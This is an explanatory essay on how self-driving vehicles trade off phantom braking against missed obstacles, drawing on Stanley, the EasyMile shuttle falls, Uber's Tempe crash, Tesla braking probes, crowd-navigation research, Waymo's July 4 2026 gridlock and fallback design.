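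The scanners measured distance well, but Stanley's estimate of its own tilt was only approximate. Thrun explains in *Stanley* that errors of less than half a degree were enough to create large phantom obstacles, because the lasers reached up to 30 metres ahead, where half a degree shifts a point up or down by about 26 centimetres. If the car pitched on a bump between two scans of the same flat ground, the measured heights could differ by more than the height of a real obstacle. In labelled test data, the simple height rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. Some of these phantoms were large enough to force the car off the road, which in a desert is worse than a needless stop.

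Equipment that could measure the tilt accurately cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the team instead used a pattern in the errors. Two points scanned at nearly the same moment had almost the same tilt error, so their height difference was reliable. The longer the gap between the scans, the further the error could drift. The new software modelled this drift by making the variance of the height difference grow in proportion to the time between the two measurements. It could then test whether a height difference was likely to be real or caused by drift.

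The test had several settings, such as the height limit and the assumed amount of drift. To choose them, the team had a person drive Stanley over ground without obstacles. The software labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted one setting at a time so that the test's results matched these labels better.

On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of the roadside strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%. This suggests that the software had not simply become less sensitive, though these figures don't measure how many real obstacles it missed. Most of the ground in the strips was flat and drivable, so even a perfect system would not have marked all of it.

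Stanley's errors, like those caused by spray, were strongly correlated, so a rule that counted frames as independent evidence would have handled them badly. The team succeeded because it could describe the correlation. Spray is harder to describe because its shape depends on the vehicle ahead, the wind and the depth of the water. A desert course also had far fewer pedestrians than a city street, and Thrun reports accuracy for terrain, not for people.

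### Two falls in slow shuttles

A needless stop can injure passengers even at walking or cycling speed. In July 2019 a 76-year-old man needed medical help after a driverless shuttle stopped abruptly in Utah. Shepardson later reported for Reuters that EasyMile, the shuttle's manufacturer, had told a newspaper it was responding to "a detected obstacle", which doesn't establish whether the obstacle was real. A Utah official said the shuttle's maximum speed was lower after the incident, and EasyMile added signs warning riders of sudden stops.

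The better-documented case happened in Columbus, Ohio, on 20 February 2020. An EasyMile shuttle carrying two passengers and a human operator had just left a stop at a recreation centre when it braked suddenly from 7.1 mph, and a 44-year-old woman slid from her seat to the floor. Five days later NHTSA barred 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers. The shuttles could still drive on public roads, which EasyMile took as a sign that the agency considered them safe for other road users.

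The cause was unknown at first. A Forbes commentary, *EasyMile Self-Driving Shuttle Banned After Sudden Stop Hurts Passenger* (2020), suggested that the shuttle had braked for a "ghost", but acknowledged that few details were available. It argued that the ban was excessive because a prototype should be cautious, and braking for nothing is much better than hitting something. That argument is sound under the cost rule above, but it concerned braking for a ghost, an error that EasyMile's later review did not find.

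Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the service, reports in *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024) that EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, similar to a steering wheel slipping in a driver's hands. The deviation broke one of a set of rules called the safety chain, and the shuttle's software stopped the vehicle whenever any of those rules was broken. EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" in a statement to Smart Cities Dive (2020). This was the manufacturer's own finding, but it is more specific than the Forbes guess, which was based on the absence of any visible obstacle.

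The Columbus fall is therefore not a confirmed case of a phantom obstacle. But Smart Columbus's account lists insects and vehicle exhaust among the things that can trigger a sudden stop when the sensors detect them, so phantom obstacles probably stopped some of these shuttles at other times. Weight distribution and road conditions could also break the safety-chain rules, so an observer outside the shuttle would have been very unlikely to guess the cause of any particular stop.

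EasyMile loosened some of the rules within its safety limits to make sudden stops less frequent. It also agreed with NHTSA to fit seat belts, play audio warnings and train operators further. *Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident of Linden LEAP* (Wanek-Libman, 2020) reported that by May 2020 the company had clearance to resume carrying passengers in the United States. Seat belts make a needless stop less likely to hurt passengers, so a shuttle can reasonably brake on weaker evidence when its passengers are belted than when they are standing.

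### The second that Uber's software waited

Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, had ample evidence that something was in the road, but its software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified the pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
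| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never predicted that the woman would keep walking. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, and 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that plan to work.

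The software now recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. But it didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was a kind of persistence rule, with a wait five times as long as in the three-frame example.

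After the one-second delay, Uber's software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a crash less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber added the delay because of false alarms, but it switched off Volvo's factory braking because that system conflicted technically with Uber's own.

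The speeds in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was doing 43 mph about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 27 metres, so it was already too late to stop. If the car had immediately begun slowing at that rate, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been around 30 mph or more.

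The earlier errors mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away, and moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 67 metres. With a better prediction at that point, the vehicle would have avoided the emergency, and there would have been no emergency response to suppress.

Uber's delay made some sense if an alert operator was ready to brake, since the operator would catch most of the hazards the software missed. But the operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the system didn't alert her when the delay began. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for failing to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine handles most of a task.

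After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to brake with up to the maximum force allowed even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber already knew the details of the crash when it made this estimate, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar cases would be.

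### The car behind

Uber had a reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of those, another vehicle rear-ended Uber's. The NTSB doesn't report how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, and drivers also rear-end vehicles that have stopped for good reasons.

The danger depends mainly on the gap and on how hard the vehicle in front brakes. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver following 1.2 seconds behind has a gap of 36 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 45 metres before its brakes come on. If the vehicle ahead makes a full emergency stop and both vehicles brake equally hard, the car behind will hit it.

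In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately after the false braking. The results indicate that a simple emergency braking system can make a hard stop in response to a very brief error, but they don't measure how often real vehicles brake for phantoms, because the team inserted the phantoms on purpose.

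Missed obstacles were still worse. When the team hid the car ahead from the software for more than 0.4 seconds, the simulated vehicle crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. Its braking system treated the reappearing car as a new object and restarted its assessment, similar to what happened in Tempe.

The team also tested having the vehicle slow down as a precaution whenever its detections became unstable. This cut crashes from 27.3% of runs to 9.4% and made trips 6.8% longer. A moderate slowdown does less harm than an emergency stop if the obstacle turns out to be a phantom, and it shortens the stopping distance if the obstacle is real. The cost rule assumes a choice between braking fully and not braking at all, which a vehicle can often avoid.

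### Phantom braking in consumer cars

The largest body of complaints about needless braking concerns consumer cars with driver assistance, in which the driver must keep watching the road. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners said the cars braked on their own while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on, often on fast roads in sunny weather with shadows on the surface.

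NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, and no collisions. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A car that loses 15 mph over two seconds falls only about 7 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, which helps explain why following cars had room to react.

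The cause is not certain. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. But complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so they don't exactly measure the number of braking events. NHTSA also noted that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

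Other inquiries concern automatic emergency braking, which usually brakes harder. NHTSA expanded and escalated an investigation of about 295,000 model-year 2019 to 2023 Honda vehicles over unintended braking that led to crashes and injuries, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA expands investigation into Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking systems*. In December 2024, the agency closed a separate inquiry with 69 complaints, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). In October 2025, it opened another with 32 complaints, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025).

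Regulators are also examining the opposite failure, in which a car doesn't brake for a real hazard. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that often comes before a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes concerns that include crashes and limited visibility. Fewer complaints about phantom braking don't by themselves show that a system has improved, because a less sensitive system would also brake less often for real hazards.

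The Tesla results don't transfer directly to robotaxis. None of the Teslas came to a complete stop, and a driver could cancel a needless slowdown by pressing the accelerator, which no one can do in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

### A second check that ignores labels

An independent layer that checks for obstacles, like the one Zoox describes, could have prevented some of the errors in Tempe. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that such a layer doesn't need to identify what an obstacle is. To avoid a collision, a vehicle needs to detect which parts of the road are occupied. Classifying an obstacle as a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other" helps to predict its movement, but the vehicle has to avoid hitting it whatever the label.

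They wanted a simpler program because nobody can prove what a large neural network will do with every possible input. They chose an existing program called Depth Clustering, which uses only the geometry of the lidar points. It starts with the lowest beam, which should hit the ground, and works up each vertical column of points, calculating the slope from one point to the next. On flat ground the slope is about 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

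The program provably can't miss an upright obstacle that two beams hit. The slope has to go from 0° to 90° in no more than two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, well above the 10° limit. Engineers can use the beam angles to work out how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. They can then limit the vehicle's speed so that it can always stop within that distance.

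In a follow-up, *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the program alongside ordinary driving software. The neural networks handle normal driving, while the geometric program checks for obstacles they miss and triggers a correction if there is a risk of collision. The team tested the design in simulation by making the main software miss obstacles.

The proof depends on every beam returning from the first solid object it meets. Rain, fog, smoke and dust all break this condition. Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the assumed lidar range tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would leave a 75-metre sensor with a range of 75 centimetres in dense fog. This estimate is probably far too pessimistic, since lidar in the Japanese weather chamber detected a human figure at 13 metres when visibility was down to 17 metres. The calculation accounts for light lost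 in the air but not for how an echo normally weakens with distance, which already limits the range on a clear day.

Shortening the range also doesn't prevent phantoms. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles, and a dense plume of spray could pass the slope test as easily as a wall. If either system can apply the brakes, their false alarms add up. If each system missed 1% of obstacles and braked needlessly once every 10 hours, and their errors were independent, the pair would miss only 0.01% of obstacles but brake needlessly about once every five hours. If both rely on the same lidar, their errors won't be independent, and the gain in safety will be smaller.

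People on foot make the trade-off even harder, because the vehicle has to allow for where they might go. Bansal and colleagues count an obstacle as a risk if it and the vehicle could occupy the same space within the time the vehicle needs to stop. At the speed of Uber's car, braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared takes almost three seconds, long enough for a person to walk about 4 metres. A check that allowed for this would probably have reacted to the woman in Tempe while she was still in the next lane, but it would also react to almost anyone standing at the kerb.

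## People who behave unpredictably

Spray and exhaust can make it hard for a vehicle to detect whether anything is there. When someone stands at the kerb, the vehicle may measure her position to within a few centimetres and still be unable to predict reliably whether she will step into the road. Better sensors can't fully remove that uncertainty, because the outcome depends on what she does next.

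### How a prediction spreads

Suppose a pedestrian is standing still beside the road. The software doesn't know how she will move over the next few seconds, so it allows for an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared in any direction. An acceleration *a*, held for a time *t*, moves her a distance of

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

A woman standing at the roadside could move half a metre in one second, 2 metres in two seconds and 4.5 metres in three. Traffic lanes are usually 3 to 3.7 metres wide, so within three seconds she could be anywhere in the nearest lane. A car at 30 mph covers about 40 metres in that time. If its planner must avoid every position she could reach, a car 40 metres away has no path past her in that lane and has to slow down, even though she may only be waiting for a bus. Planning less far ahead wouldn't help much, because the car needs about four and a half seconds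 to stop from 30 mph under moderate braking.

This is a worst case, because after three seconds she would be jogging at 3 metres per second, and few people at a kerb suddenly start to jog. A planner can instead give each possible position a probability and ignore the least likely ones. But it can't ignore many, because hitting someone is much worse than stopping needlessly.

New measurements arrive several times a second and shrink the area again, so a vehicle can slow down, move closer and check whether she has moved. This works reasonably well with one person, but in a crowd everyone has a spreading area, and together these areas can cover the whole road.

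### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

More accurate prediction looks like the obvious cure. In his doctoral thesis at Caltech, Trautman argues that even perfect prediction would not be enough. Suppose the robot knew exactly where each of *n* people was going to walk. Its planner would look for the path *f*_R with the lowest cost

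$$J(f_R) = c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

where *f*_1 to *f*_n are the people's future paths, and *c* adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for hitting anyone. As *n* grows, the people's paths fill more of the same space, and even the cheapest path left for the robot becomes more expensive. In a dense enough crowd there is no free path. Uncertainty makes this worse, because each person then takes up more room in the prediction.

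People in crowds constantly adjust to one another, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed does not account for this. Trautman gives the example of a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. The robot predicts that they will stay in a row, so it goes all the way round them. If a person walked towards the same row, somebody would move aside. Trautman asks the reader to imagine a room where everyone planned like the robot and the whole crowd tried to edge along the wall.

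The argument shows that freezing must happen at some crowd density, but not whether that is the density of a busy pavement or a packed stadium.

### Predicting people and robot together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's at the same time. For each person, and for the robot, the program starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over entire smooth paths. It combines them like this:

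$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\prod_i p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

Here *z* stands for the observations so far, the product includes the robot, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The term *ψ* links the paths. For every pair, at every moment, it contributes a factor of

$$1 - \alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* is a safety margin and *α* sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 if they are *h* apart and 0.99 at three times that distance. Any combination of paths that includes a collision is therefore very unlikely, while one in which both sides bend a little can still be likely.

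The program draws random paths for the robot and the people around it, weights each combination of paths by *ψ* and chooses the most probable combination. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, and the program repeats the calculation with new observations. If somebody doesn't move aside, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption that she will, and the robot goes round her.

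Trautman rejected a simpler design that predicts how people would react to each path the robot might take. That design is based on the assumption that the robot can control the crowd, which he thought would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

The first test used more than eight minutes of video filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In ten runs, the planners started where a real pedestrian had started and had to reach the same destination through the crowd. A planner that treated the other people's paths as fixed always reached the destination, but it sometimes made large detours. On average, its route was about 6% longer than the pedestrian's, while the joint planner's was about 2% shorter.

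The people in the video couldn't react to the robot because it wasn't there when they were filmed. They had made room for a pedestrian, and the test only checked whether the planner predicted the gap. Trautman and Patel later acknowledged this kind of limit in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. In their view, simulation can show that a method will probably fail among real people, but not that it will work.

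For *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues drove a robot through lunchtime crowds in a Caltech cafeteria. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the team shaped it roughly like a human torso and put a sun hat on it. The robot had to travel 6 metres in each run. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the way, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

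| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts people and robot together | 89 | 28% |
| Same, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

Another planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe, up to 0.3 metres per second. It had no unsafe runs, but it clearly showed the freezing robot problem. It stopped moving forward when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, about half the density of a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd.

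The comparison has some weaknesses. The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. The team collected 488 runs out of about 800 attempts. The planner with the 63% failure rate often crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough, so some of its failures may be due more to the hardware than to its predictions. Even the joint planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

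A cafeteria robot is also very different from a car. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot can approach people to see whether they make room. A car at 30 mph is about 45 times faster and may kill someone if its prediction is wrong.

### Newer planners in simulation

Most research on interactive planning for cars uses simulators built from recorded traffic. One of them, nuPlan, gives each planner a score out of 100 that combines progress, collisions, comfort and other measures.

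*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) comes close to testing Trautman's claim about perfect prediction. In ordinary traffic, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 92.8 when it assumed that everyone else would keep their current velocity, 93.8 when given their exact future paths, and 41.1 with no predictions. The crude prediction was therefore nearly as useful as a perfect one. On 80 harder scenes, which included jaywalkers and parked vehicles in the way, the planner scored only 41.9 with the crude prediction. The paper reports no perfect-prediction result for these scenes, presumably because the simulated traffic reacted to the car, so the traffic's future paths depended on what the car did.

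Planners that model these reactions do better on the hard scenes. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) introduces one called Flow Planner, which scored 61.8 overall, compared with 52.9 for Diffusion Planner, an earlier learned planner. Both scored lowest in scenes with jaywalkers, where Flow Planner got 43.6 and Diffusion Planner got 26.2.

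These scores also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. In nuPlan they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and one may insist on going first regardless of the car being tested. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned drivers that sometimes yield or edge around an obstacle. On its hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3 and Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. This reversed their ranking, so a test in which no simulated driver makes room can favour the wrong planner.

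Training among simulated road users that react also seems to help. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested two versions of a driving program at a busy junction in Frankfurt. With plans updated every half second, the version without this training collided in 14.0% of six-second simulations and the version with it in 5.8%, which is still far too often for a real street.

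A planner can avoid collisions by never moving, so collision rates alone don't show whether it has stopped freezing. *Shift & Drift* (2026) gives examples of planners colliding and freezing. During a right turn among many pedestrians, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner kept going and collided, while two other planners yielded. Diffusion Planner also froze on an empty road. On an extremely dense street, all five planners failed. These scenes were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common each error is. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still treats freezing as a separate research problem, with new methods appearing as recently as 2025.

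### The duck and the cyclist

*For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) describes the best-known case of a car stopping for strange behaviour. One of Google's cars encountered an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the street and waving a broom at it. The car stopped and did not continue.

Stopping was reasonable, and most human drivers would probably have done the same. Deciding when to start again is harder. Johnson describes the car as "apparently perplexed", but this is a reporter's guess, and his article gives no technical cause. The software may not have recognised her, since at the time it looked for pedestrians as column-shaped blurs of pixels. Or it may have recognised her but found no path that was safe wherever she went next. When a car got stuck like this, a Google researcher had to take the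 wheel.

A cyclist in Austin, Texas, told a similar story on an online forum in 2015. He was balancing on his bike at a four-way stop, without putting a foot down, as he waited for a Google car that had arrived just before him. Whenever the car began to move, he rolled forward slightly to keep his balance, and the car stopped again. He said this went on for about two minutes. His account is plausible, because cyclists also roll forward slightly when they set off, but it doesn't include the car's data.

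Google already knew that too much caution caused problems. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing faults found in testing, told Johnson that if a car always yields, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day". Google therefore programmed its cars to inch forward when it was their turn at a four-way stop. This is a simple form of the cooperation Trautman describes, because other drivers can see from the movement what the car is about to do. Inching forward is also fairly safe, since a car moving that slowly can stop almost at once.

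### If the car always yields

Fairfield was talking mainly about pushy motorists. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied the same idea to pedestrians, modeling crosswalk encounters as a game of chicken. In general terms, the payoffs of such a game are as follows:

| | Car yields | Car continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Person steps out** | Person crosses at once, car loses time | Collision, the worst result for both |
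| **Person waits** | Both lose time | Car passes at once, person loses time |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which one side goes and the other gives way. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose that crossing at once is worth *s* to the pedestrian, being hit costs *H*, and the car fails to yield with probability *q*. Compared with waiting, stepping out is worthwhile if

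$$q < \frac{s}{s+H}$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, *q* has to be below about one in a million for stepping out to be worthwhile. Few pedestrians would trust an approaching driver that much. The Register (2016) summarised the argument by saying that pedestrians know other humans may run them over. If they believe that an automated vehicle will always stop, *q* is practically zero and they can step out whenever they like. The vehicle can't deter them by appearing to continue, because they don't believe it will.

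Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity" around automated vehicles. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, he thought this could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but that slow trips might put people off using the vehicles. Maclean's pointed out that Volvo and Google had a strong incentive to avoid any contact with pedestrians, because they had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles.

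The prediction holds only if pedestrians know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people who are unsure might wait. That deterrent is probably weaker now, since a robotaxi with sensors on its roof and an empty driver's seat is easy to recognise.

Experiments give the model some support. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes earlier studies of a step-by-step version of the game. The model could fit people's choices, but they behaved as if a collision mattered less than it would in real life. The laboratory setting may partly explain this, as *OpenPodcar2* (2026) reports that people in early laboratory studies didn't consistently behave realistically, and that virtual reality helped. The 2026 experiment used a real automated vehicle and fitted the model to people's behaviour as they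 met it. But safety rules kept both the people and the vehicle slow, and neither could swerve, so the results don't show what people would do in front of a car travelling at 30 mph.

Some evidence from the street also suggests that people take advantage of robotaxis. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack by vandals that left a Waymo passenger helpless. A human driver might have tried to get away. Still, Waymo's passengers pay for about 500,000 trips a week, so pedestrians haven't brought the service to a standstill. The simple model leaves out several reasons why pedestrians might not take advantage of robotaxis. Most other cars still have human drivers, a robotaxi may fail to detect someone, and many people don't want to hold up strangers for no reason.

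A roadside object could have a similar effect. Qi Alfred Chen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues found that a box, a bicycle or a traffic cone might be enough to make a driverless vehicle stop dangerously in the middle of a street or on a motorway exit, as summarised in the university's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars*. The objects are real, so filtering out false detections wouldn't help. The planner has to judge whether something beside the road is likely to get in the way, and if it is too cautious, a harmless object can stop the car just as a person can. The finding shows that such stops are possible, but not how often they happen in ordinary traffic.

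### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections as the crowds milled around, and that some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded vehicles, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen.

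None of these reports establishes that unpredictable pedestrians stopped the cars, so this may not have been the freezing robot problem on a large scale. Heavy traffic can trap any vehicle. The rush home also can't have caused all the stalls, because the city's emergency centre received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began.

The clearest sign of a planning error was a line of Waymos that sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it (SFist, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, 2026). Human drivers further back slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. In a traffic jam, a broken-down car looks much like one waiting to move, so the Waymos may have predicted that the car in front would soon do so.

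Waymo at first blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Its spokeswoman Sandy Karp later said the problems had several causes and accepted that the company's cars had "contributed to congestion" in the Presidio neighbourhood. There were other causes. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that more people came than expected, many in their own cars, and SlashGear also mentions unexpected road closures. In a letter, Uber blamed Waymo for key obstructions, but the two companies compete for passengers.

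At least two Waymos made the opposite mistake that night and drove over lit fireworks. One, carrying Rose Peterson and her fiancée, had stopped at an intersection when a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. The car then drove forward, and the firework exploded underneath. The car kept going until it stalled at another intersection, where the couple got out and walked. The other car was empty and caught fire. It is unclear from the reports whether the software failed to detect the fireworks or detected them and treated them as harmless.

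Waymo had prepared for the crowds. It sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to drive stuck vehicles by hand. Matthew Raifman, who researches automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, called the failures foreseeable, because it is normal for tens of thousands of people to go to a marathon or a festival on a weekend in a big city. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked California to set operating standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

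## When stopping is not the safe choice

On 4 July 2026, stopped Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco. A stopped car can't run anyone over, but it can block the traffic behind it, and other vehicles can crash into it. An automated vehicle therefore needs rules for where to stop, how long to stay there and when to try something else. Engineers call this part of the design the fallback.

### From a fault to a standstill

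A fallback begins when the vehicle detects a fault or an impasse. A fault might be a failed sensor, a crashed computer or a wheel that spins when it shouldn't. In an impasse, everything works but the planner can't find an acceptable path. Some impasses are hard to recognise, as when Waymos queued behind a disabled one, so the software also needs a timer to check whether the vehicle is making progress.

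The vehicle then has four main options.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and carry on | Nearly everything | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Others hit the vehicle or can't get past |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, a view to the side, an accurate position | The vehicle hits someone beside it |
| Leave the road, for example at the next exit | Nearly everything, for longer | The vehicle drives further with a fault |

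The safest places to stop are the hardest for a vehicle to reach, so a vehicle with a serious fault may only be able to stop in its lane. For example, a car that has lost all its cameras and lidars can do little except brake.

After stopping, the vehicle can switch on its hazard lights and wait for help, or it can look for another way forward. Waiting is safer when the software doesn't know what is around the vehicle, but moving is safer when the vehicle is somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing or a flooding road.

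A simple calculation compares the risks of staying in the lane and pulling over. Suppose that *n* vehicles will approach from behind while the car is stopped, and that each has a small chance *q* of hitting it. If the manoeuvre itself has a probability *m* of causing an equally bad crash, and the roadside is safe, pulling over is the better choice when

$$m < nq$$

If a car stopped for 20 minutes in a motorway lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 333 vehicles would approach it. If each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting the stopped car, the total risk would be about 0.33%. On a quiet street where one vehicle came past during a one-minute stop, the risk at the same odds would be 0.001%. A pull-over with a 0.01% chance of a crash would therefore be safer than staying in the lane on the motorway, but not on the quiet street.

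In reality, each approaching vehicle is also more likely to hit a stopped car on a fast road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 109 metres from 67 mph. The calculation also leaves out the harm a stopped car does by being in the way.

### What "minimal risk" means

Most discussions of fallbacks use the term "minimal risk condition", which comes from J3016, a set of driving automation definitions from the engineering society SAE. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes J3016's description of a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the risk doesn't have to be objectively minimal and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway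 could therefore meet the definition.

Laws can be similarly vague. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) quotes Nevada's definition, under which a vehicle without a human driver must reach "a reasonable safe state" if a failure of its driving system leaves it unable to drive. That state may include a complete stop, but the definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. It also covers only such failures, so it doesn't clearly apply to a car that is working properly but has nowhere to go.

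Nevada set a different requirement for vehicles with an operator on board. When the transport company Keolis applied to test a shuttle there in August 2017, it had to affirm that the vehicle could safely alert the operator to take control if the technology failed. Only a vehicle without an operator had to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

Stopping was a sensible default for that shuttle, an Arma from the French company Navya. It was limited to 16 mph, normally drove well below that, and made only right turns on a 0.6-mile loop. It couldn't leave its mapped path, even to get around a parked van. If something blocked the way, an attendant could steer around it with a hand-held controller and then switch back to automatic driving. A stop would usually be short, and anyone approaching from behind on a 25 mph street would have time to react. The main danger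 was to the passengers, as the falls in EasyMile's shuttles later showed.

On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, the shuttle met a lorry reversing into an alley. According to Navya's data, which the NTSB checked against video, the shuttle detected the lorry 45 metres away and began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres away and almost stationary, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.

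The lorry kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant banged on the window, but the lorry's front tyre hit the shuttle's body 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

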